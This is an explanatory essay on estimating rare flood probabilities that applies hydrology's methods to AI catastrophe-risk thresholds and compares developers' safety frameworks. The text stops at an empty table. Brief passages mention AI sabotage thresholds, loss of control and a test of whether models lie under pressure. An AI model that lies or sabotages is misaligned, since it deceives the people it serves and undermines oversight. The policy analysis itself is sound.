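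Hydrologists can supplement a short record with data from neighbouring rivers. Twenty gauges with 50 years each provide 1,000 years of measurements, and even if the rivers differ in size, their flood-frequency curves may have a similar skew. Bulletin 17C therefore combines the skew at one gauge with a regional figure. In the Colorado table, the 100-year one-hour rainfall is 2.61 inches from the Fort Collins gauge alone and 2.40 inches from the regional analysis.

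A thousand years of measurements pooled from several sites contain less information than a thousand years at one site, because a big storm hits several gauges at once. Pooling also works only if the floods have similar causes. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019) gives the example of America's Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where some floods come from tropical storms and others from ordinary weather systems. Analysts should fit a separate curve to each kind and then combine the curves.

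Old flood marks on walls and bridges extend the record back. Each mark gives the height of one flood, and if people would have marked any other flood that high, the water stayed lower in the years without marks. On the Big Sandy River in Tennessee, three floods exceeded 18,000 cubic feet per second before the gauge was installed. Knowing that only these three floods were that large adds 35 years to the record.

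Bulletin 17C represents the size of the flood in each unmeasured year as a range, such as zero to 18,000. A computer fits a curve to the measured floods and uses it to estimate the probable sizes of the others. It then fits a new curve to the measured and estimated floods together, and repeats these two steps until the curve stops changing.

Large floods deposit silt and gravel high above the normal channel and scar trees along the banks. Geologists can date these traces using tree rings or radiocarbon. Floods known only from such traces are called palaeofloods, and including them can make a flood record 10 or even 100 times as long as the measurements alone.

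England and colleagues work through an example from the American River in California, using both gauge records and flood deposits. The gauge recorded 77 yearly peaks between 1905 and 1997, the largest of them 298,000 cubic feet per second. Deposits along the river point to four much larger floods in the past 2,000 years. Three, from around 1437, 1574 and 1711, reached at least 400,000 cubic feet per second, and one from around the year 650 reached at least 600,000.

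| Annual exceedance probability | Best estimate (cubic feet per second) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 317,500 | 268,800 to 364,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 580,200 | 469,300 to 720,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 941,200 | 702,800 to 1,325,300 |

Even with 2,000 years of evidence, the top of the range for the 1-in-10,000 flood is nearly twice the bottom. The probability of a flood of a given size is even more uncertain. A flood of 710,000 cubic feet per second falls within the ranges for both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so its probability is uncertain by a factor of at least ten. The ranges also depend on the assumption that floods follow a log-Pearson curve.

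Evidence from before the gauge record can also make a flood look rarer. In June 1965, Plum Creek in Colorado reached 154,000 cubic feet per second, 35 times the next-largest flood on its gauge. An analyst with only the gauge record would treat this as the worst flood in about half a century, but geological evidence suggests that it was the worst in more than 900 years.

Storm transposition estimates floods in a river basin using storms recorded nearby. Hydrologists move each storm over the basin on a map and calculate the flood it would have caused. Engineers also use the method to estimate the probable maximum precipitation. Suppose a region has one storm of a certain size per century, and the basin covers a hundredth of the region. If the storm is equally likely to strike anywhere in the region, the chance of it centring on the basin is about 1 in 10,000 a year. But mountains and distance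 from the sea make some places more exposed than others, so the estimate depends on how far engineers are willing to move a storm.

### Reclamation's limits on extrapolation

At a 1999 workshop, the Bureau of Reclamation set out how far each kind of evidence can credibly be extrapolated. Swain and colleagues reproduce the limits, and the bureau's 2019 guidance repeats them unchanged. The "typical" column is for the data most sites have, and the "optimal" column is for the best data anyone could expect in the western United States in the foreseeable future.

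| Evidence | Typical limit | Optimal limit |
|---|---|---|
| River measurements at the site | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| River measurements across the region | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| River measurements and palaeofloods at the site | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rainfall measurements across the region | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| River measurements and palaeofloods across the region | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
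| Several regional data sets combined | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first row follows a rule of thumb that hydrologists should not extrapolate beyond twice the length of the record, and few western gauges have run for more than 100 years. Palaeofloods at one site have a limit because the climate more than 10,000 years ago was too different from today's for floods from that time to be informative. The limit for regional rainfall comes from the difficulty of finding enough independent measurements in mountainous country.

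The limits are judgements, and Swain and colleagues call them a guide. Bulletin 17C has no such table, and says that the acceptable amount of extrapolation also depends on the decision and on how much uncertainty people can tolerate. But USGS also warns, in *Flood-frequency estimation for very low annual exceedance probabilities* (2020), that extending a gauge record below 1 in 1,000 leaves large uncertainty. The bureau's underlying argument, that nobody can verify a curve far beyond the data, is hard to dispute.

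The Bureau of Reclamation sometimes wants estimates for floods with an annual chance as low as 1 in 100 million. Swain and colleagues write that floods beyond the credible limits "border on the unknowable" and that their uncertainty is too large to quantify. The bureau caps its estimates at the probable maximum flood, and its *Design Standards No. 14* (2013) applies the same rule. The cap prevents absurd results, but it assumes that engineers have found a true maximum, and the National Academies saw no compelling evidence that rainfall has an upper limit.

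Most dams don't need such figures. About two-thirds of Reclamation's dams can safely pass the probable maximum flood, and Swain and colleagues expected that an ordinary frequency analysis would be enough for about 80% of the others. The rest, roughly 7% of all its dams, would need more elaborate studies. For these, the bureau recommends combining several methods, because the rainfall, peak flow and reservoir level in a single storm can have return periods that differ by a factor of ten or more.

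The limits also affect how engineers can check the strictest dam guidelines. Reclamation's guideline for a dam that could kill 1,000 people is a 1 in a million yearly chance of failure, which is rarer than any flood in the table. Engineers can still estimate a chance that small by multiplying the probabilities along an event tree. If floods above the 1-in-50,000-year level would break the dam one time in 20, the yearly chance of failure from those floods is 1 in a million. The estimate depends heavily on the 1 in 20, which is usually expert judgment.

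### Asking experts

In structured expert judgement, also called expert elicitation, an organiser asks several specialists for probabilities or ranges and their reasons, then combines the estimates by a stated rule. The Bureau of Reclamation recommends it for the factors that add most to the uncertainty in a flood estimate.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a version that tests the experts first. The organiser adds questions from the same field whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser does, or soon will. For each one, an expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers, and an expert whose ranges contain only 10 is overconfident. Very wide ranges would also contain most answers, so the score rewards narrow ones as well. The organiser then gives the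 most weight on the real question to the experts with the best scores.

In dozens of studies of this kind, on subjects from volcanoes to nuclear accidents, most experts gave ranges that were too narrow. A few usually did well, and averages that weighted experts by their scores have generally been more reliable than simple averages.

Dam engineering has its own example of experts underestimating their uncertainty. In the 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked seven leading soil engineers how high a test embankment on soft clay could go before it collapsed. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. Three or four of the ranges should have contained it, but none did.

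Agreement within a team is therefore weak evidence that its estimate is right. FERC observes that experts analysing a dam rarely agree on every detail but can usually agree on the main decisions. That agreement is useful for running a dam safety programme, but it doesn't test the probabilities. Cooke's method tests experts, but only on questions whose answers can be checked. An expert who is good at estimating next year's highest river level may be no better than anyone else at estimating the 10,000-year flood, and there are no known answers to check those estimates against.

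### When nothing has happened yet

Sometimes the only evidence about an event's risk is that it has never happened. Surgeons face this problem when they report a series of operations without a death. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them that zero deaths so far does not mean zero risk, and recommend a simple rule for calculating how high the risk could still be.

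The chance of *n* years without the event, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls as the yearly probability *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is down to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works when *n* is above about 30. A hundred event-free years put the upper bound at about 3% a year. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 event-free years. Reclamation's 360 dams and dikes would need 83 years without a single failure to accumulate that many, and the bound would apply only to their average failure rate.

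Geology sometimes provides a much longer record than river gauges do. England and colleagues describe terraces along the North Platte in Wyoming whose undisturbed ground shows that no flood above 45,000 cubic feet per second has reached them in 7,000 years. By the rule of three, the yearly chance of such a flood is at most about 1 in 2,300. This is a strong result, given that the largest flood on the gauge was only 20,000 cubic feet per second, but it doesn't show that the chance is as low as 1 in 10,000.

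The rule gives an upper bound, which people can mistake for a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds. Suppose a dam has three independent safeguards, and each has worked in all of 100 tests. The rule allows a failure rate of up to 3% for each, which gives 27 in a million for all three failing together. But the chance that all three failure rates are as high as their bounds is much less than 5%, so the combined figure is more pessimistic than it looks.

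The rule also uses only the number of trials without a failure. If a new floodgate has worked 100 times and similar gates fail once in 1,000 uses, an engineer has good reason to think its failure rate is far below 3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should begin with a probability distribution based on such knowledge and then update it with the failure-free record. This usually gives a better estimate for decisions when a relevant history exists. Without one, the result depends mostly on the starting distribution, so analysts who choose very different ones can still disagree widely after seeing the same record.

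AI developers have very short records by this measure. Suppose five companies have each operated advanced models for four years without causing a catastrophe, which makes 20 developer-years. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9% per developer per year. The chance of such a clean record would be 82% if every developer's true yearly rate were 1 in 100 and 99.8% if it were 1 in 10,000, so the record is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

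Even the 14% assumes that the developer-years are independent and that each has the same chance of a catastrophe. Companies that use similar training methods and safeguards could share a weakness, in which case 20 developer-years would provide less evidence than 20 independent trials. And if each new model is more capable than the last, a year without a catastrophe with an old model may be little evidence about the risk from its successor.

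## Standards for hazards that change over time

Pooling gauges, dating flood deposits and counting failure-free years all rest on the assumption that floods are as likely in future years as they were in past ones. Hydrologists call this assumption stationarity, and they call a change in the probabilities over time non-stationarity. When a city paves over its fields, more rain runs into the river, and warmer air holds more water, so floods can become more likely to overtop the same dike.

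When a hazard changes over time, "the 100-year flood" no longer refers to one fixed level. *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) gives an example in which water exceeds a certain level on average once in 100 years in the climate of 2015, once in 90 years in the climate of 2065 and once in 70 years in the climate of 2100. If the yearly chance is constant, a return period determines both that chance and the chance over any longer period, but if the yearly chance changes, a rule that sets one no longer determines the other.

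### The dispute over stationarity

In *Stationarity is dead*, published in *Science*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that engineers throughout the developed world had designed their waterworks on the assumption of stationarity, meaning that nature varies within an unchanging range, which they could estimate from gauge records. They wrote that climate change was altering that range, so stationarity should "no longer serve as a central, default assumption".

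Hydrologists already knew how to correct a flood record for a new dam or a growing suburb, because they could study similar changes in other river basins and check their forecasts against what happened there. Climate change affects every basin at once, so they have no basin where the same change has already played out to check their forecasts against.

When a hazard changes over time, an analyst can let the fitted curve change too, for example by assuming that the location parameter rises linearly and estimating the slope from the record. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) argued in *Stationarity is undead* that this can add more uncertainty than it removes. The analyst has to estimate at least one more parameter from the same short record, and also has to choose which parameter changes and whether it follows a line, a curve or a sudden step. Several choices may fit the past about equally well but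 give different estimates for the future.

Serinaldi and Kilsby reanalyzed three published examples, from rivers in North Carolina, New Jersey and the northern plains, and added the confidence intervals. They concluded that trend models chosen only because they fit the data may not improve estimates of extreme floods, and that a wrong model can easily give physically inconsistent results. They would use a trend model only if analysts had identified a well-defined mechanism behind the change, because the model assumes that the trend will continue throughout the structure's life. Otherwise, they would keep the constant curve and state its uncertainty openly.

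Part of that uncertainty comes from persistence, meaning that wet years can cluster for decades even in a stable climate. A gauge installed in a dry spell may then record a rise that looks like a trend.

In *On Critiques of ‘Stationarity is Dead’* (2015), Milly's group agreed that extra parameters make estimates less precise and that gauge records alone may not reveal the effect of climate change. But they were more worried about the opposite error, missing a real trend because natural variation hides it. Physics gives good reason to expect a change, which will grow over the decades that a dam or sewer is in use. They saw no sense in ignoring it "just because it is difficult to quantify". They proposed estimating trends by combining climate theory, models, measurements and expert opinion, but admitted that nobody had yet found a suitable successor to stationarity.

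Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, compared three methods on 1,250 American rivers. They fitted flood-frequency curves to the first half of each river's record and checked which method best predicted the second half. The first method kept the curve constant. The second fitted a trend and extended it into the second half. The third also fitted a trend, but used it only to update the curve to the end of the first half, and then held the curve constant.

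The constant curve did best overall, and extending the trend was rarely best. But where people had physically changed the river basin during the first half of the record, the updated curve was strongly preferable to the other two.

This supports Serinaldi and Kilsby's objection to extrapolating from a single gauge. It is weaker evidence against Milly and colleagues, who never proposed relying on gauges alone and who expect climate change to have a larger effect in future than it had in the records Luke and colleagues used. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Serinaldi (2018), in *Untenable nonstationarity*, questioned whether the usual statistical tests for trends can justify a non-stationary model at all. *A generalized design flood estimation framework under stationary and non-stationary scenarios* (2025) still describes the debate as "ever-ongoing" and offers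 a method meant to work whether or not conditions are stationary.

### Measuring risk over a design life

Engineers who have a rough idea of how the yearly chance will change can still write a standard, provided they say which years it covers. If *p*₁ is the chance of an exceedance in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second, and so on, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance in *n* years is:

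1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If a structure fails whenever the water exceeds its design level, its chance of failure over a design life of *n* years is the chance that the water exceeds that level at least once in those years. Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, examined how this measure behaves when the yearly chances change.

Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding this year, and the chance grows by 2% a year. It will be 1.02% next year and 1.78% in the thirtieth year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is 33.5%, compared with 26% if the yearly chance stayed at 1%.

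Another option is to keep the return period but redefine it as the expected waiting time, the average number of years until the first exceedance. Rootzén and Katz object that engineers can no longer tell from this average how the risk is spread over the years, and that it depends on what happens after the structure has gone. The expected wait for the first flood at the house is 47 years if the chance of a flood keeps growing indefinitely, but 63 years if it stops growing after year 30, by which time the mortgage has ended. The chance of a flood during the mortgage is 33.5% in both cases.

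| | Constant chance | Growth for 30 years, then constant | Growth without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of flooding in year 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of flooding in year 30 | 1% | 1.78% | 1.78% |
| Chance of at least one flood in 30 years | 26% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Expected wait for the first flood | 100 years | 63 years | 47 years |

Rootzén and Katz prefer to set the chance of overtopping during a dike's lifetime and then calculate the height it requires, which they call the design life level. In their invented example, the typical yearly maximum and its variability both rise by 0.2% of their starting value each year. To have only a 5% chance of overtopping between 2015 and 2064, a dike must be 11.5 metres high. Engineers who assumed the 2015 climate would last would build it to 10.9 metres, which leaves a chance of about 6.5%. The same standard for 2065 to 2114 would require a height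 of 12.6 metres.

A limit on the total risk over a lifetime can still allow a high annual risk in the final years. Rootzén and Katz also studied the chance of unusually warm winters in Fort Collins. They calculated the temperature that a winter's coldest night has a 10% chance of exceeding at least once between 2021 and 2100. The annual chance was negligible in 2021 but reached 2.1% by 2100. They therefore suggest a companion measure that limits the chance in the riskiest single year. To keep that chance to 1 in 1,000, the dike would need to be 12 metres high.

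Estimates of these measures remain uncertain. At Manjimup in Western Australia, where heavy winter rain has been declining, Rootzén and Katz put the 5% design life level for 2011–2060 at 121 millimetres in a day, with a standard error of 36 millimetres. Most of that error comes from uncertainty about the shape of the fitted tail, the same difficulty as with the Fort Collins rainfall. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the decline will continue in a straight line. Rootzén and Katz advise engineers to plan at the design stage for strengthening the structure later, and to update the risk estimates regularly.

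### What engineers and insurers do

Most official flood estimates still assume stationarity, meaning that the probability of an extreme event does not change over time. According to the UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all make this assumption. Engineers routinely treat only the average sea level as changing.

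Engineers commonly add a climate allowance, such as an extra 20% on the estimated flow. If every storm in Fort Collins became 20% heavier, the daily rainfall now reached once in 100 years would be reached about once in 50, based on the curve with a shape of 0.20. A 20% allowance therefore covers roughly a doubling of the yearly chance, which takes 35 years if the chance grows 2% a year.

The United States is trying to build the change into its rainfall estimates. Its current rainfall atlas, Atlas 14, assumes stationarity, meaning that the probability of extreme rainfall doesn't change over time. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) says the replacement, Atlas 15, would have two volumes. The first would estimate present-day rainfall, allowing for trends in past measurements. The second would multiply those estimates by factors from climate models to project rainfall up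 to 2100. NOAA leaves other agencies and users to decide how to apply the estimates. In ASCE's *Good news for engineers* (2025), an engineer named Walker calls Atlas 15 a transition away from "doing everything based on historical observations".

Atlas 15 has been delayed. NOAA released a pilot version for Montana in September 2024. In 2025 the Daily Herald reported that the climate projections had been on hold for months after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review. NOAA later confirmed that it was going ahead with both volumes, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, though slides by Smith (2025) described a full release with a single volume and no projections. NOAA had planned to publish preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states at the beginning of 2026. In May 2026 it was still preparing them and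 expected to release them by September, according to its *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026). Atlas 14 remains the standard until the final version of Atlas 15 replaces it.

A 2022 US law requires NOAA to update its rainfall estimates at least every ten years, according to a flyer republished by the Bassett Creek Watershed Management Commission in Minnesota.

The Dutch keep the permitted flood probability fixed, and water authorities must check at least every twelve years whether their main defences still meet it, using current knowledge of water levels and soil. The signal value gives them about two decades' notice before a dike falls below the legal minimum.

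Insurers have an easier task because they can reprice most contracts every year, but they still have to decide how much weight to give recent years.

### Hurricane rates after 2005

Catastrophe modellers used to estimate hurricane frequency from the average since about 1900. The Atlantic had been unusually active since 1995, and several strong hurricanes hit the United States in 2004 and 2005. In 2006 Risk Management Solutions, one of the main modelling firms, replaced the long-term average in its standard model with a forecast for the next five years, based partly on the views of a small panel of hurricane scientists. The change raised average modelled losses by about 40% in Florida, in the south-east and along the Gulf coast. Its competitors offered their own "near-term" hurricane rates alongside the long-term ones.

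Critics doubted that anyone could forecast hurricane landfalls five years ahead, and Florida's expert commission kept using the long-term record to vet models. After Wilma in October 2005, no major hurricane (category 3 or higher) struck the US mainland until Harvey in August 2017.

That quiet period is only weak evidence against the forecast. Major hurricanes had struck the mainland about six times a decade on average. At that rate, the chance of none in the five years from 2006 to 2010 was 5%. If the true rate had been a third higher, the chance would have been 1.8%. The outcome was unlikely at either rate, and it favours the long-term rate by a factor of less than three. Insurers could act on the new rate within a year, but five years of results were too few to show whether it was right.

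### If an AI hazard grew much faster

A climate allowance or a twelve-year review works because the chance of a flood usually rises slowly, over decades. The danger from AI systems could grow much faster. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 now and doubled every year, it would be about 1 in 24 after twelve years.

| Year | Chance in that year | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|
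| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 4 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.015% |
| 7 | 1 in 1,560 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 1.0% |

The ten-year total is about 1%, a hundred times what a constant annual probability of 1 in 100,000 would give, and half of it comes from the last year. The doubling would have to stop before year 18, when the formula gives a probability above 100%. But a regulator who approved the first year's figure and didn't review it for ten years would have missed nearly all the risk.

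Nobody has measured such a doubling in the risk of catastrophe, but researchers have measured growth in what AI systems can do. METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), reports that the length of task models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length here means the time a skilled person takes to do the task. At that pace, it grows about tenfold a year.

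METR's figure measures growth in capability, not harm. The tasks behind it are largely software work, whereas the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who can use a model, how well its safeguards hold, what materials an attacker needs and how defenders use the same technology. That chance could fall while capabilities rise, or stay close to zero for years and then jump when a model can first complete a step that attackers had been unable to take. The figure does show how quickly evidence about AI systems goes out of date. A safety test from a year ago may have been run on a model that could handle tasks only a tenth as long as today's best model can.

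The table below shows how much the speed of change matters. The last row assumes, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the chance of harm grows at the same rate as task length.

| If the yearly chance … | it rises tenfold in |
|---|---|
| grows by 2% a year | 116 years |
| doubles every year | 3.3 years |
| doubles every 3.6 months | 12 months |

In the hydrologists' dispute, Serinaldi and Kilsby would allow a trend if a well-defined mechanism explained it. AI developers can see their models becoming more capable, but they have no established formula for turning capability into a probability of catastrophe, and no record of catastrophes to fit one to. Extending an assumed growth rate for ten years would therefore be even less reliable than the extrapolated trends that did poorly in the test of 1,250 rivers. A new model is more like a river basin that has just been built over, where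 the better course was to update the estimate and hold it constant. A developer could do the same if it also stopped relying on the estimate after a short time.

### Expiry dates and cumulative limits

A risk threshold for AI would therefore need an expiry date. The simplest version applies to the finding that a developer meets the limit. If the estimated yearly chance doubles every *d* years, it reaches the limit after:

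*d* × log₂(limit / estimate)

An estimated chance of 1 in 100,000 that doubled every year would reach a limit of 1 in 10,000 in 3.3 years, so a finding that the chance is below the limit could last that long. If the chance might double every 3.6 months, the finding would have to expire within a year. If the estimate were half the limit, the finding could last one year in the first case and 3.6 months in the second. Since nobody knows the doubling time, a regulator would have to choose a cautious one. It would also have to end the approval early if the developer released a much more capable model or weakened a safeguard. Anthropic's framework already has a threshold for how far AI accelerates AI research, and crossing it would be another reason for an early review.

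The limit should expire too. Eijgenraam showed that the acceptable flood probability falls as the wealth behind a dike grows. If AI systems take over more of the economy and a failure could do more damage, a probability that was acceptable at first may become too high.

Expiry dates alone are not enough, because a regulator could renew a threshold indefinitely or relax it a little each time. A developer whose yearly limit started at 1 in 100,000 and doubled at every annual renewal could pass ten reviews and still reach the 1% total. A cumulative limit prevents this by capping the chance over a whole period, for example at 0.1% over the next ten years, which is about 1 in 10,000 a year if the risk is constant.

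A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow the doubling hazard for four years and stop it in the fifth, when the chance reaches 1 in 6,250. The ten-year limit would rule it out from the start, because the projected total risk is ten times the limit. The developer would then have to show that the risk will grow more slowly, or commit in advance to safeguards that keep it down.

The cumulative limit needs a yearly limit as well, just as Rootzén and Katz paired their lifetime measure with a cap on risk in the worst year. Otherwise a developer could use up the whole 0.1% in one year, at ten times the yearly limit. The cumulative limit also depends on a projection of future risk, the part of the calculation that hydrologists trust least. A developer that assumed no growth would report a ten-year total of 0.01% and pass easily. To catch that mistake, the regulator would need to add up the yearly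 estimates as they are revised and count the total against the original ten-year limit, instead of restarting from zero at each renewal.

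## What AI safety frameworks use in place of yearly probabilities

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI set no limit on the chance of a catastrophe, either in a single year or over several years. They mostly list abilities that would make a model dangerous and promise stronger safeguards for models that have them. Company staff then judge whether the safeguards are good enough, for example whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The numbers in the frameworks measure the speed of AI research, the size of a disaster or the results of a test.

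### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The last covers models that automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

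For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include programs that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model. It recommends that all developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

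"Significantly more likely" compares two probabilities without giving either. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a small group causes a biological catastrophe without help from AI. A model that raised this chance by 50% would add 1 in 20,000 a year. If the original chance were 1 in a million, the same 50% increase would add 1 in 2 million, a hundredth as much. Anthropic does not specify whether the proportional increase or the added risk has to stay small.

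The research threshold includes a number. Anthropic would consider it crossed if AI progress reached double both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold. A year at double the pace would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold.

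This threshold was hard to apply even with a number. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic withheld some of the forecasts, so outsiders can't check the decision.

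Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to keeping records of all critical development work and having AI systems search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic must also carry out ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review, but it does not automatically have to stop development.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise on absolute risk

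In the first version of the policy, Anthropic set out the safeguards it would need to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, ended that unconditional promise.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral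 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on in important decisions.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving a model that has crossed the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a competitor has such a model and isn't containing the risk, which is when the pressure to continue would be greatest. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider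 pausing.

Dam owners do not face this problem, because if Reclamation lowers a reservoir to make a dam safer, no other owner has a reason to raise theirs. European insurers compete, but they must all meet the same minimum capital rule. Anthropic's argument is a good reason for a common rule, but it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If every developer used the same argument, no limit would bind any of them.

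Anthropic still reports on absolute risk. Every three to six months, it publishes a report that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. If the argument depends heavily on the danger other companies' models pose anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The policy does not require the reports to give a probability.

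The company has also dropped a number that it could not use. Its first policy called for tests to show a sixfold "buffer", meaning that a model could be trained with six times the resources and still not cross a threshold. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the figure in October 2024. A Dutch engineer can measure the half metre between a dike's design level and its crest, but Anthropic had no comparable way to measure how far a model was from a dangerous ability.

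### OpenAI and the release of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In each area, a model can reach a High or a Critical level. A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified those safeguards.

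For biological weapons, a model is rated High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because small increases compound. If each of five new models raised the risk by 20% over the one before, the risk would be about 2.5 times the original, even though each increase looked small.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. It treats the results as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes an exception based on what competitors do. If another company releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax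 its own, provided it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

The Critical level came into use on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

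OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring was also using about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had contributed to these decisions.

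OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

The threshold therefore led to expensive precautions before OpenAI was sure that Astra had crossed it. This is good evidence that capability thresholds can change what a company does. But the framework sets no limit on the risk that may remain at release, so nobody can check Astra's remaining risk against one, as they could for a repaired dam.

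OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count under this framework but fall below the "thousands" of deaths in the first document. The two thresholds are points on the same exceedance curve, so the chance of exceeding the lower one is at least as high and probably much higher.

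In this second framework, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It will release a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", but it describes those levels using three tiers of capability and gives no probability. As a safety margin, it may treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, as it did with Astra. It also records why it accepted the risk and what might invalidate that reasoning, much as in a dam safety case.

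### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company tests for warning signs that a model is approaching one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company tightens security against theft and writes a safety case, which an internal committee must approve before the model's general release.

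Several of these levels refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, the same kind of quantity as the annualised life loss of a dam. Reclamation's guideline gives a figure for annualised life loss. Google DeepMind gives no figure for expected harm, so the phrase describes the right quantity but sets no limit on it.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, came closer to a numerical limit in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. It set a similar limit for dishonesty, requiring a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

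Anyone with access to the model and the questions can check such a limit. But a failure rate per question is different from a yearly chance of harm. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^14). In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse one question every time and answer another every time. Any harm would also depend on how useful the answer was and who received it.

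| Developer | Number in the framework | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
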